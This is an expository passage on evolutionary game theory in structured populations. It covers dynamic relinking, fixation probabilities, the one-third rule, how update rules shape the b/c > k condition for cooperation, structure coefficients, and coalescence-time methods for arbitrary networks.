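If links change much faster than strategies, the result has a simple mathematical form. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, assumed in 2006 that any two unlinked players form a link at some rate, and that links break at a rate that depends on the two players' strategies. Before anyone changes strategy, the share of possible links that exist between players of types i and j settles at

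φᵢⱼ = αᵢαⱼ/(αᵢαⱼ + γᵢⱼ)

where αᵢαⱼ is the rate of forming a link and γᵢⱼ the rate of breaking one. A player's total payoff is then the same as in a well-mixed population where each payoff in the original matrix is multiplied by the corresponding φ.

In their numerical example, α is 0.4 for everyone, so links form at a rate of 0.16. Links between two cooperators break at a rate of 0.1, links between a cooperator and a defector at 0.8, and links between two defectors at 0.32. The table applies these rates to a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5, and to a snowdrift game where getting home is worth 1 and clearing the road costs 0.8.

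| | Both cooperate | Cooperator meets defector | Defector meets cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links that exist | 61.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Donation game, original payoff | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Donation game, effective payoff | 0.308 | −0.083 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Snowdrift, original payoff | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Snowdrift, effective payoff | 0.369 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0 |

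In the effective donation game, mutual cooperation yields more than exploiting a cooperator, but defecting is still better against a defector. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperators take over if their share starts above about 37%. In the effective snowdrift game, cooperating is better against either strategy, so even a single cooperator can take over. The original snowdrift game would have settled at one third cooperators.

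Relinking does not change the payoffs of a single game. A defector still earns 1 from a cooperator, but seldom keeps one as a neighbour. If every kind of link broke at the same rate, all the payoffs would shrink by the same factor and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Relinking can help cooperation because different kinds of link break at different rates, whereas drawing new partners completely at random leads back to the well-mixed result.

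The difference in lifetimes also has to be large enough. In the donation game, the dilemma turns into a stag hunt when φ for mixed pairs, divided by φ for cooperating pairs, is less than 1 − c/b. In this example, links between cooperators last eight times as long as mixed links, and the ratio is 0.27, below the limit of 0.5. If they lasted only twice as long, with links forming at the same rate, the ratio would be 0.72 and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators would then have a chance only if b were more than 3.6 times c.

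Pacheco and colleagues assigned these rates according to strategy, without modelling how players recognise a defector. A cooperator can end a link that a defector wants to keep, which is realistic for friendships but less so for neighbours on a street. A later review of this framework, *Coevolution of Cooperation, Response to Adverse Social Ties and Network Structure*, reports that cooperation increases further when players differ in how they respond to bad links.

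The formula assumes that links change much faster than strategies. Pacheco and colleagues tested it outside that limit by simulating 100 players, starting from a complete graph with half of them cooperating. Its prediction held until links changed about ten times more slowly than strategies. Once they changed about 100 times more slowly, the outcome was that of the original prisoner's dilemma, and cooperators disappeared.

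## Fixation in finite populations and the benefit-to-cost rule, from 2004

Most of the simulations so far measured the share of cooperators that a large population maintains. Under weak selection, copying soon leaves only one strategy. Wang and colleagues show, on a 100 × 100 lattice with T = 1.7 and death-birth updating, that cooperators and defectors coexist in constantly shifting patterns at a selection strength of 0.1, but at 0.01 the strategies drift almost at random until one takes over. A long-run share means little in the second case, so theorists instead use the fixation probability, which is the chance that a single cooperator's strategy takes over a population of defectors.

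Theorists say that selection favours a strategy if a single newcomer using it has a chance above 1/N of taking over a population of N players. In a well-mixed population, 1/N is the newcomer's chance if payoffs have no effect, because every player is then equally likely to become the ancestor of everyone. On a network with hubs, the chance without payoff effects depends on where the newcomer starts, but it still averages 1/N over all starting positions. In a population of 100, a strategy that takes over 1.1% of the time counts as favoured, even though it dies out the other 98.9% of the time.

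### The Moran process and the one-third rule

The standard model of a finite, well-mixed population is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. In each step, one player reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random player. Suppose a mutant always has fitness r and everyone else has fitness 1. Whenever the number of mutants changes, it is then r times as likely to rise as to fall, which gives a fixation probability of

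(1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/rᴺ)

Among 100 players, a mutant with a 10% advantage has a 9.1% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral one. A mutant with a 10% disadvantage still takes over about three times in a million.

In a game, fitness also depends on how many players use each strategy. In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, set fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, where a small w means weak selection. They asked whether one tit-for-tat player can take over a population that always defects. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 in each round, the totals over ten rounds are:

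| | Meets tit-for-tat | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat earns | 30 | 9 |
| Defector earns | 14 | 10 |

Under the replicator equation, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share starts above 1/17, or about 6%. A single tit-for-tat player in a large population is below that threshold, so the strategy should disappear. In a finite population, its share can rise past the threshold by chance, after which selection favours it.

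Nowak and colleagues found a simple condition for when this happens more often than chance. Let R and S now be a newcomer's payoffs against another newcomer and against a resident, and let T and P be a resident's payoffs against a newcomer and against another resident. In a large population under weak selection, selection favours the newcomer if

R + 2S > T + 2P

If each strategy is the best reply to itself, this holds exactly when the newcomers' threshold under the replicator equation is below one third. Over n rounds, tit-for-tat's threshold is 1/(2n − 3), so selection favours it when n is above 3. The effect is small because the analysis assumes weak selection. With ten rounds, 100 players and w = 0.0001, tit-for-tat's chance of taking over rises from 1% to about 1.02%.

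Tit-for-tat needs longer games in very small populations, because a player who helps an opponent is helping a large part of its competition. It needs more than 6.75 rounds among four players and more than 10.5 among three. In a donation game without repetition, the condition becomes b − 3c > b, which is never true. Finite population size therefore doesn't help unconditional cooperators unless the population also has some structure.

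Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explain where the third comes from. Most invasions fail early, so the population spends more time with few newcomers than with many. In a population of 100, a player of one strategy replaces a player of the other an average of 1.8 times per invasion attempt while there are 10 newcomers, but only 0.2 times while there are 90. Averaged over all these replacements, a third of the opponents a player meets are newcomers and two thirds are residents. The payoffs that matter are therefore (R + 2S)/3 for newcomers and (T + 2P)/3 for residents.

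Under stronger selection, the threshold must be lower than one third, because newcomers are less likely to survive the early phase in which they earn less. The rule also differs from risk dominance, which determined which convention prevailed in the models with mistakes. Risk dominance corresponds to a threshold below one half, and under weak selection it determines which of two strategies is more likely to replace the other. If strategy A needs 40% of the population to spread and B needs 60%, selection opposes both A and B newcomers, but it opposes A newcomers less.

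Nowak and colleagues used the same idea to redefine evolutionary stability. In the classical definition, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if selection opposes every rare alternative in an infinite population. For a finite population of N players, they required that a single newcomer have lower fitness than the residents and a fixation probability below 1/N. In one of their examples, two strategies are both stable in the classical sense. In a finite population, only the second is stable with up to 12 players, both are stable with 13 to 52, and only the first is stable with 53 or more.

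### Networks that amplify or suppress selection

In 2005, Erez Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak put the Moran process on networks and called the subject evolutionary graph theory. A player still reproduces with a chance proportional to its fitness, but its offspring can replace only a neighbour. Links can have directions and weights, which set how often offspring go to each neighbour. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak first studied mutants with constant fitness, so that only the network could change the outcome.

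The result depends on each node's temperature, defined as the sum of the weights on the links leading into it. The hotter a node is, the more often its occupant is replaced. The fixation probability equals that of the Moran process for every r if and only if all nodes have the same temperature. If every individual has k neighbours and picks one at random, each node receives k links of weight 1/k, so its temperature is 1. Square lattices and random regular graphs therefore don't change such a mutant's fixation probability.

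A star, in which every outer node is linked only to a central hub, has very unequal temperatures. With 99 outer nodes, the hub's temperature is 99 and each outer node's is 1/99. A mutant on an outer node can spread to another only by replacing the hub's occupant and then reproducing from the hub before a resident replaces it. Higher fitness helps in both steps, so on a large star a mutant of fitness r is about as likely to take over as one of fitness r² in a well-mixed population. A 10% fitness advantage gives a mutant a 17% chance of taking over, compared with 9% in a well-mixed population.

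Theorists call such a network an amplifier of selection. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* (2025) defines an amplifier as a network that raises the fixation probability of every advantageous mutant and lowers that of every disadvantageous one, compared with a homogeneous population. A suppressor does the opposite. The most extreme suppressor is a line of nodes on which offspring move in only one direction. The descendants of the first node eventually fill the whole line, so a mutant reaches fixation only if it arises there, and the probability of that is 1/N regardless of its fitness.

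Lieberman and colleagues also described "superstars", more elaborate networks that they said could amplify selection without limit. Their formula for the fixation probability was 1 − r⁻ᵏ, where k is a parameter of the design, not the degree. *On the fixation probability of superstars* proved the formula wrong for k = 5, although its authors still believed the qualitative claim. EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory* notes that the average time to fixation goes to infinity as amplification increases.

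These results are for birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating, when the occupant of a star's outer node dies, the hub's offspring always replaces it without competition, so fitness matters only when the hub's own occupant dies. *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory* traces how the star changes from an amplifier under birth-death rules to a suppressor under death-birth rules. The update rule matters just as much for cooperators, whose fitness depends on who their neighbours are.

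### Deriving the rule b/c > k

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection favours cooperation in the donation game if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is greater than the number of neighbours k. Their derivation assumes the following:

- The network is fixed and everyone has k neighbours.
- Updating is death-birth, and players add up their payoffs from all neighbours.
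- Selection is weak, so w is close to zero.
- The population is much larger than k.
- The network has no short loops, so the pair approximation applies.

The pair approximation, which gave poor results at low noise, is much simpler under weak selection, because cooperators' success hardly affects where they are.

When w is close to zero, the share x of cooperators changes very slowly, while the number of links between cooperators settles quickly. It stops changing when such links form as often as they disappear. Suppose a cooperator's offspring takes the site of a dead defector. It gains a cooperating neighbour in its parent, plus any cooperators among the site's other k − 1 neighbours. If a defector's offspring takes the site of a dead cooperator, the parent is a defector, so the links that disappear are only those to cooperators among the other k − 1. Both kinds of replacement are equally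 common while x is steady, so

1 + (k − 1) × q(C|D) = (k − 1) × q(C|C)

Here q(C|C) is the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q(C|D) is the chance that a defector's neighbour does. Since the two must average out to x over the whole population,

q(C|C) = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1)

When each individual has four neighbours and 10% of the population cooperates, 40% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with 6.7% of a defector's. Even when cooperators are extremely rare, a third of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate.

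*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* points out that this clustering comes from neutral drift, not the game, and that under weak selection the evolution of cooperation does not affect the pattern of clusters. Two equally fit strains of bacteria would cluster in the same way. In Nowak and May's model, by contrast, payoffs determined where clusters grew and what shape they took.

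Now suppose a player dies, and two of its neighbours, a cooperator and a defector, compete for the empty site. Both received the same from the dead player, so that benefit makes no difference. Among its k − 1 other neighbours, the cooperator has on average (k − 1) × [q(C|C) − q(C|D)] more cooperators than the defector has, which the first equation shows is exactly one. It therefore receives b more than the defector, but it also pays c to each of its k neighbours. Its lead is

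b − kc

which is positive if b/c > k. Adding neighbours makes cooperation more expensive without increasing the cooperator's advantage of one extra cooperating neighbour.

In the example with four neighbours and 10% cooperators, the cooperator earns 1.2b − 4c and the defector earns 0.2b. With c = 1, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 1 if b = 5, but −0.4 and 0.6 if b = 3. The difference doesn't depend on x, so selection favours the same strategy throughout the invasion. In a large population, a lone cooperator's fixation probability is about 1/N + w(b − kc)/2. With N = 100, w = 0.001, k = 4, b = 6 and c = 1, this is 1.1%, compared with 1% without selection, and a lone defector among cooperators has a chance below 1%.

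Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule by simulating a million invasions for each setting, with w = 0.01, populations of 100 and 500, and degrees from 2 to 10. They included rings, lattices, random regular graphs, random networks and scale-free networks, using the average degree as k for the last two. The results agreed well with the rule, but cooperators generally needed a benefit-to-cost ratio somewhat above k. The gap was smaller in the larger population and widest on irregular networks with an average degree of 10. Later work replaced the approximation with exact conditions for finite and irregular networks.

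The rule resembles the one biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed for help among relatives, in which b/c must exceed 1 divided by their genetic relatedness. On a network, 1/k takes the place of relatedness. Ohtsuki and colleagues concluded that cooperation should be more common where people have few close ties, and proposed experiments to test this.

The threshold also depends on how success is defined. In a 1998 model by van Baalen and Rand that includes empty sites, a few cooperators can begin to spread among defectors if b/c exceeds k²/(k − 1). With four neighbours, this threshold is about 5.3, compared with 4 under the b/c > k rule. Their condition covers only whether rare cooperators increase, while a fixation probability covers the whole invasion.

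### The replicator equation on graphs

The same method works for other games. It gives the correction Δ used above for the snowdrift game, which a large regular network adds to S and subtracts from T. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, derived its general form for four update rules:

- Death-birth: Δ = [(k + 1)(R − P) + (S − T)]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]
- Imitation: Δ = [(k + 3)(R − P) + 3(S − T)]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)]
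- Birth-death and pairwise comparison: Δ = [(R − P) + (S − T)]/(k − 2)

Under imitation, a randomly chosen player either keeps its strategy or takes a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness. R − P is the difference between what the two strategies earn against their own kind, which matters because players of the same kind cluster. S − T is the difference between what they earn against each other, and it is lower for a strategy that helps its rivals. Death-birth updating gives R − P k + 1 times the weight of S − T, while birth-death updating weights them equally.

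For the donation game, R − P = b − c and S − T = −(b + c). The table shows the cooperators' lead over defectors with Δ included, with numbers for k = 4 and c = 1.

| Update rule | Cooperators' lead | b = 5 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | −c | −1 | −1 |
| Death-birth | k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Imitation | k[b − (k + 2)c]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] | −0.29 | 0.57 |
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | −kc/(k − 2) | −2 | −2 |

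Only the signs can be compared between rows, because each update rule runs at its own speed. Death-birth updating again requires b/c > k, while imitation requires b/c > k + 2. The threshold is higher under imitation because the updating player's own payoff also counts. Defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators there, so they are less likely to switch. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that imitation is equivalent to death-birth updating on a network where each player is also its own neighbour. If that loop counts as two links, every player has k + 2 links, and under both rules b/c must exceed the number of links.

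In other prisoner's dilemmas, death-birth updating can lead to a mix of cooperators and defectors. With R = 5, S = 0, T = 8, P = 1 and three neighbours, Δ is 2, which changes S to 2 and T to 6. The effective game is then a snowdrift game, and half the population ends up cooperating. With R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, Δ is 3 and the effective game is a stag hunt, in which cooperators win if they start as more than 5/7 of the population.

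Death-birth updating can also favour the convention with the higher payoff over the safer one. In one of Ohtsuki and Nowak's coordination games, two players who choose A each earn between 1 and 3, and two who choose B each earn 2. If their choices differ, the A player earns 0 and the B player earns 1. B is always the safer, or risk-dominant, convention. But on a network where each player has four neighbours, A wins from a wider range of starting shares than B does if two A players each earn more than 2.6. Under birth-death updating, the network instead increases B's advantage.

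In the ordinary form of rock-paper-scissors, where a win gains as much as a defeat loses, the added terms are proportional to the original payoffs, so the population follows the same neutral loops at a different speed. This is consistent with the steady shares on Tainaka's lattice, because selection there is as strong as it can be, with the winner of an encounter always replacing the loser. With less symmetrical payoffs, the update rule again affects the outcome. In one example, the well-mixed population spirals outwards until strategies die out. On a graph where each individual has three neighbours, death-birth and imitation updating make the population spiral inwards to stable coexistence, but birth-death updating does not.

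### Why birth-death updating gives cooperators no help

Under birth-death updating, b drops out of the comparison, so cooperators do no better at b = 100 than at b = 5, even though they cluster just as much as under death-birth updating.

The reason is the distance between competitors. Under death-birth updating, the players who compete for a site are both neighbours of the dead player, so on a network without triangles they are two steps apart. A cooperator helps only its immediate neighbours, so it doesn't help its competitor. Under birth-death updating, the outcome at the edge of a cluster depends on whether a cooperator or the defector next to it reproduces first. The cooperator again has one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour, so both receive help from the same number of players. In the example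 with 10% cooperators and four neighbours, each receives 1.2b, and the cooperator also pays 4c.

Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that under weak selection, birth-death updating never favours cooperation on a regular network, regardless of how many cooperators there are at the start or how they are arranged.

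Pairwise comparison has the same Δ, so the Fermi rule at very high noise does not help cooperators either. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, Δ is (1 − T)/(k − 2) under this rule, which is negative for any T above 1. This agrees with the lattice simulations, in which the highest temptation at which cooperators survived fell to 1 as noise increased. The cooperation that Szabó and Tőke found under the Fermi rule therefore depends on payoffs affecting copying substantially, and weak-selection theories cannot explain it. Under death-birth updating with T = 1.5 and four neighbours, by contrast, Δ is 0.35, and the equation predicts a mixture with 70% cooperators.

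Which update rule is realistic depends on the population. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, interpret death-birth updating as social learning, in which a random person reconsiders their strategy and chooses among the neighbours' strategies in proportion to how successful those strategies are. The imitation rule better describes someone who also weighs their own success, and pairwise comparison better describes someone who compares themselves with one acquaintance. With four neighbours, these small differences in learning raise the required benefit-to-cost ratio from 4 under death-birth updating to 6 under imitation, while under pairwise comparison no ratio is high enough for selection to favour cooperation.

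### Evolutionary stability that depends on degree

Birth-death updating never favours cooperation in the donation game, but the degree of the network can still affect which strategies are stable in other games. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, extended the theory to three strategies on random regular graphs. They call a strategy stable for a given population size and degree if neither of the other two has a higher fitness than the residents or takes over more often than expected by chance.

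Degree matters because invaders cluster. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal describe a group of rare invaders under weak selection as a line, since each invader has on average one other invader among k − 1 of its neighbours. Invaders therefore play 1/(k − 1) of their games against other invaders, however rare they are in the population. This fraction is half with three neighbours, but only 1% with 101. A strategy that does badly against itself is therefore a poor invader on a network of low degree.

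This can make one strategy in a rock-paper-scissors cycle stable, which is impossible in an infinite well-mixed population. Suppose paper earns 1 against paper, while scissors earns 1.2 against paper and nothing against scissors. With three neighbours, rare scissors players earn (1.2 + 0)/2 = 0.6 per game on average, less than paper's 1, so they cannot invade. With ten neighbours, they earn (8 × 1.2 + 0)/9, or about 1.07, so they can invade. The threshold is seven neighbours. In Dubey and Chakraborty's version of the game, the strategy that becomes stable when players have few neighbours is likewise the one that earns most against its own kind. They suggest this could help explain why a single type often dominates in nature even where the types beat one another in a cycle.

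They also examined a coordination game in which all three conventions are stable in an infinite well-mixed population. Below a critical degree, only the convention with the highest payoff among its own users remained stable, so a group of newcomers could overturn one of the others. This does not hold for every coordination game. In Szabó and Fáth's stag hunt, stag pays more than hare, but under Dubey and Chakraborty's conditions for two strategies, hare is still stable in a large population at any degree of three or more.

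The third example is a contest over territory. Hawks always fight, doves always give way, and "bourgeois" players fight only for territory they already hold. If fighting costs more than the territory is worth, the bourgeois strategy is stable in an infinite well-mixed population. On a network, it stops being stable when players have fewer than a critical number of neighbours. Respect for ownership may therefore be less secure among animals that compete with only a few neighbours.

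Dubey and Chakraborty mapped the stable regions for populations of 11 to 200 and for every degree from three up to a complete graph, always with ten newcomers. The theory is less reliable in parts of these maps, because ten newcomers are a small minority among 200 players but nearly everyone among 11, and the pair approximation is meant for populations much larger than the degree. The low-degree results for the larger populations are the most reliable, though they too apply only to weak selection and birth-death updating.

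## Exact conditions for cooperation on any network, 2007 to 2026

The b/c > k rule came from an approximation for large networks without short loops. In 2007, Taylor, Day and Wild found an exact condition for networks that look the same from every node, such as rings and lattices. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, selection favours cooperation in the donation game if

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

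where N is the number of players. Chen proved in 2013 that this holds for every finite network in which all players have k neighbours. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, gave new proofs and derived the matching condition for imitation, [N(k + 2) − 2k − 2]/(N − 2k − 2). For 100 players, the thresholds are:

| Neighbours k | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.26 | 6.56 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 11.98 |
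| 49 | 2,401 | None |
| 50 | None | None |

The simple rule is therefore accurate when players have few neighbours relative to the population size. When everyone is linked to half the population, a cooperator's help benefits its competitors so much that no value of b is large enough to favour cooperation.

Allen and Nowak also express the condition for cooperation under each update rule as a comparison of average payoffs. A cooperator must earn more on average than players two steps away under death-birth updating, and more than its immediate neighbours under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison.

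The order of birth and death matters less than whether payoffs affect the first step or the second. If a random player reproduces and its offspring is more likely to displace a neighbour with a low payoff, the condition for cooperation is the same as under death-birth updating, even though birth comes first. If players with low payoffs are more likely to die and a random neighbour's offspring replaces them, cooperation fails as it does under birth-death updating.

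The usual explanation for that failure is that cooperators help the neighbours they compete with. Allen and Nowak consider this incomplete, because cooperation also fails under birth-death updating when players play on one network and reproduce on another. Their more direct explanation is that a cooperator's neighbours receive more help on average than the cooperator does.

Under death-birth updating, cooperation is harder to evolve when the two networks overlap less. In a large population where everyone has four neighbours on each network, selection favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds 4 when the networks are identical, or 8 when only two of each player's neighbours are the same on both. With no overlap, selection never favours cooperation.

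### One number for a network's structure

The donation game is only one of many games, but its threshold is enough to solve the others. Corina Tarnita and colleagues proved in 2009 that, under weak selection, the condition for cooperation to do better than defection in any two-player, two-strategy game has the form

σR + S > T + σP

Nowak and colleagues call σ the structure coefficient. It depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1 and the condition is the same as risk dominance. A higher σ gives more weight to what players earn against others using the same strategy.

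In a large population under death-birth updating, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1) if everyone has k neighbours, so it is 3 on a ring, 5/3 with four neighbours and 9/7 with eight. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's coordination game, A does better than B if two A players each earn more than 2 + 1/σ. This threshold is 2.33 on a ring, 2.6 with four neighbours, which matches their value, and 3 in a well-mixed population.

To find σ for a given network and update rule, a researcher needs only the donation game's threshold, (b/c)*:

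σ = [(b/c)* + 1]/[(b/c)* − 1]

With 100 players and four neighbours each, the exact threshold of 4.26 gives σ = 1.61, slightly below the value of 5/3 for a very large population.

The condition shows which strategy is more likely to replace the other, but not whether either takes over more often than expected by chance. In the donation game, the two criteria are equivalent.

When Nowak and colleagues reviewed the subject in 2010, they had an exact σ for only one network with unequal degrees, the star. For other such networks, they relied on simulations in which the average degree seemed to take the place of k, as long as degrees did not vary too much.

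### Tracing ancestry backwards

In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016), Allen, Lippner and colleagues solved the problem for every network, including those with links of different strengths. Under death-birth updating, if payoffs have no effect, the new occupant of a node is the offspring of a random neighbour, so a player's ancestry, traced backwards in time, is a random walk from neighbour to neighbour. Once the walks from two players meet, the two have a common ancestor and so the same strategy.

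The procedure has four steps:

1. For each pair of players i and j, define the coalescence time τᵢⱼ as the average number of moves before random walks from i and j meet. In each move, one of the two walkers, picked at random, goes to a random neighbour.
2. Write an equation for each pair. The coalescence time is 1 plus its average value after the next move, and it is zero if the walkers are already together. Solve all the equations at once.
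3. Calculate t₁, t₂ and t₃, where tₙ is the average coalescence time between the two ends of an n-step random walk. The walk starts at each node with a probability proportional to its degree.
4. The threshold is (b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

If links differ in strength, the walkers choose between them in proportion to their strength.

The threshold makes sense because tₙ is also the expected time that players n steps apart spend with different strategies before one strategy takes over. A cooperator misses out on b for time t₁, while its neighbour defects. A competitor two steps away saves c for time t₂, while it defects, and misses out on b for time t₃, while its own neighbour defects. The cooperator's net advantage is therefore b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂.

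For networks where everyone has k neighbours, *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3. With 100 players and four neighbours, these are 99, 98 and 122, and the threshold is again 98/23, or 4.26.

A line of four players is small enough to solve by hand. Its coalescence times are:

| Pair | Coalescence time |
|---|---|
| An end player and its neighbour | 15/7 ≈ 2.14 |
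| The two middle players | 23/7 ≈ 3.29 |
| Players two steps apart | 32/7 ≈ 4.57 |
| The two end players | 39/7 ≈ 5.57 |

The last value is 1 more than the one above it, because any move from the two ends leaves the walkers two steps apart. The averages follow from where short walks end:

- A one-step walk is equally likely to cross each of the three links, so t₁ = (2.14 + 3.29 + 2.14)/3 = 2.52.
- A two-step walk returns to its start two thirds of the time and otherwise ends two steps away, so t₂ = 4.57/3 = 1.52.
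- A three-step walk connects an end player and its neighbour half the time, the two middle players 5/12 of the time and the two ends 1/12 of the time, so t₃ = 2.90.

The threshold is 32/21 divided by 8/21, which is 4. Of the six ways to connect four players, the line is the only one on which selection can favour cooperation.

### Stars that become cooperative when joined

On a star, every walk with an odd number of steps has the hub at one end and a random leaf at the other. So t₃ equals t₁, and no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. The leaves compete with one another only when the hub's occupant dies. They all received the same help from that occupant, so a cooperating leaf's payoff is lower than a defecting leaf's by c.

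A single link between the hubs of two stars changes this. Suppose everyone on one star cooperates and everyone on the other defects. When the defecting hub dies, its leaves have earned nothing, while the cooperating hub has earned nearly b − c from its leaves. When the cooperating hub dies, its leaves have earned b − c and the defecting hub almost nothing. Cooperators have the advantage in both cases, but a lone cooperator must first take over its own star, where selection opposes it. The overall threshold is 2.5 if the stars have many leaves and 2.67 if they have ten each.

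| Network with many leaves | Threshold b/c |
|---|---|
| One star | None |
| One star with its leaves linked in pairs | 8 |
| Two stars, leaf of one linked to hub of the other | 3 |
| Two stars, leaf linked to leaf | 2.8 |
| Two stars, hub linked to hub | 2.5 |
| Very many stars, all hubs linked to one another | 1.5 |

In the last network, players have two neighbours on average, so selection can favour cooperation even when b/c is below the average degree. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Fotouhi and colleagues found that joining networks can promote cooperation even if each network is uncooperative by itself.

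On some networks, the threshold is negative. A cooperator's competitors two steps away then receive help for longer, on average, than the cooperator does, so a larger b makes cooperation less successful. Selection can favour spite, paying a cost to harm someone else, on these networks. In a well-mixed population of 100, the threshold is −99, so selection favours a player who pays 1 to harm each partner by more than 99, because each competitor then loses more than the player spends on all 99 partners.

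A low threshold also does not guarantee a high chance of success, as *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) shows. Two joined stars with ten leaves each have 22 players and a threshold of 2.67, while a network of 22 players with three neighbours each has a threshold of 3.75. With c = 1, a cooperator's lead is 1.52b − 4.07 on the stars and 5.33b − 20 on the other network, so once b exceeds about 4.2, a cooperator is more likely to take over the network with the higher threshold.

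### Strong ties and real networks

On large networks, the threshold is approximately 1 divided by the average chance that a neighbour picked by a player picks that player back. If everyone has k equally strong links, this chance is 1/k, so the threshold is k, the familiar rule. Unequal links raise the chance and so lower the threshold. In a large population where each player has one close partner and four weaker links, the threshold is 2.8 if the close link is five times as strong as the others and 1.4 if it is 20 times as strong, compared with 5 if all five links are equally strong.

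Allen and colleagues therefore conclude that cooperation does best where people have strong ties in pairs. Their formula for islands with very little contact between them gives the same result. For 100 players, the threshold is close to 1 if they live in pairs, 4.26 on islands of five and 2,401 on two islands of 50.

They also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, generated from ten standard models. Selection could favour cooperation on 71% of them, and the threshold on those networks was always above the average degree. Networks with the same average degree had widely different thresholds. Some six-player networks had different thresholds despite having identical lists of degrees, so no formula based only on degrees can be exact.

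| Network | Players | Average degree | Threshold b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Co-authors in gravitational physics | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

These values depend on which relationships count as links. For zebras and wild asses, networks that included every observed association behaved like well-mixed populations, but networks that gave most weight to preferred companions could support cooperation. The calculations average each player's payoff over its neighbours, so a hub gains nothing from playing more games, unlike in Santos and Pacheco's simulations. The method can also use total payoffs, which give a different threshold.

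### Directed, layered and changing networks

Researchers have since extended the method in many ways, which Wang and colleagues' October 2026 review sorts by how much of the derivation they change. A new network only requires solving the same equations again. A new game changes which coalescence times appear in the condition, while a new way of copying or a network that changes over time requires redoing the derivation from the start.

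Su, Allen and Plotkin (2022) studied directed networks, where one player may be able to help another who cannot help in return. Selection could still favour cooperation on these networks, even though a one-way link prevents mutual help between the two players it connects. Cooperation did best when an intermediate share of the links ran one way.

On a multilayer network, the same people interact in several settings, such as work and friendship, and success in one setting affects whom others copy in another. Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2022) found that connecting the layers tends to promote cooperation. In some cases, selection favoured cooperation in every layer, although it would have opposed it in each layer alone.

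Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) let the whole network switch between different structures. The switches did not depend on anyone's strategy, unlike the changes in Pacheco and colleagues' relinking model. Switching could favour cooperation even if each structure would have inhibited it had the network kept that structure permanently.

### Groups and games that change

In games with more than two players, a single structure coefficient is no longer enough. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* gives the exact condition for a ring on which each player's payoff comes from a group made up of itself and its two neighbours. If the population is large, it can be read off the border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors:

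- If the cooperator at the border dies, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours competes with a defector who has one.
- If the defector at the border dies, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour competes with a defector who has none.

Selection favours cooperation if the two cooperators' payoffs add up to more than the two defectors'. In a public goods game where each cooperator contributes 1 and the group multiplies the pot by r, the cooperators' total is 5r/3 − 2 and the defectors' is r/3. Selection therefore favours cooperation when r is above 1.5, compared with 3 in a large well-mixed population.

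According to Wang and colleagues, the exact condition for public goods games on regular networks depends on the clustering coefficient, which the pair approximation leaves out. Calculating the condition requires coalescence times only for pairs of random walkers, because payoffs rise in proportion to the number of cooperators. More complicated games can also require the times for three walkers to meet, which for 100 players adds 161,700 triples to the 4,950 pairs. Sheng and colleagues (2024) found that group interactions can promote cooperation on a broad range of networks, most consistently on those made up of several connected communities.

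The game itself can also change with play, for example when people who cooperate preserve a shared resource. Suppose two cooperators next play a donation game with benefit b₁, and any other pair plays one with a smaller benefit b₂. If games change much faster than strategies, R is b₁ − c and T is b₂. The structure coefficient then gives the condition for cooperation to do better than defection in a large population with k neighbours each:

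b₁/c > k − (k − 1)(b₁ − b₂)/(2c)

With four neighbours and c = 1, selection opposes cooperation in a fixed game with b = 3.5 or b = 3. But if b₁ is 3.5 and b₂ is 3, the threshold for b₁ falls to 3.25 and selection favours cooperation. Under pairwise comparison, σ is 1 and cooperation succeeds if b₁ exceeds b₂ by more than 2c, even though selection never favours cooperation in fixed donation games on regular networks under this rule.

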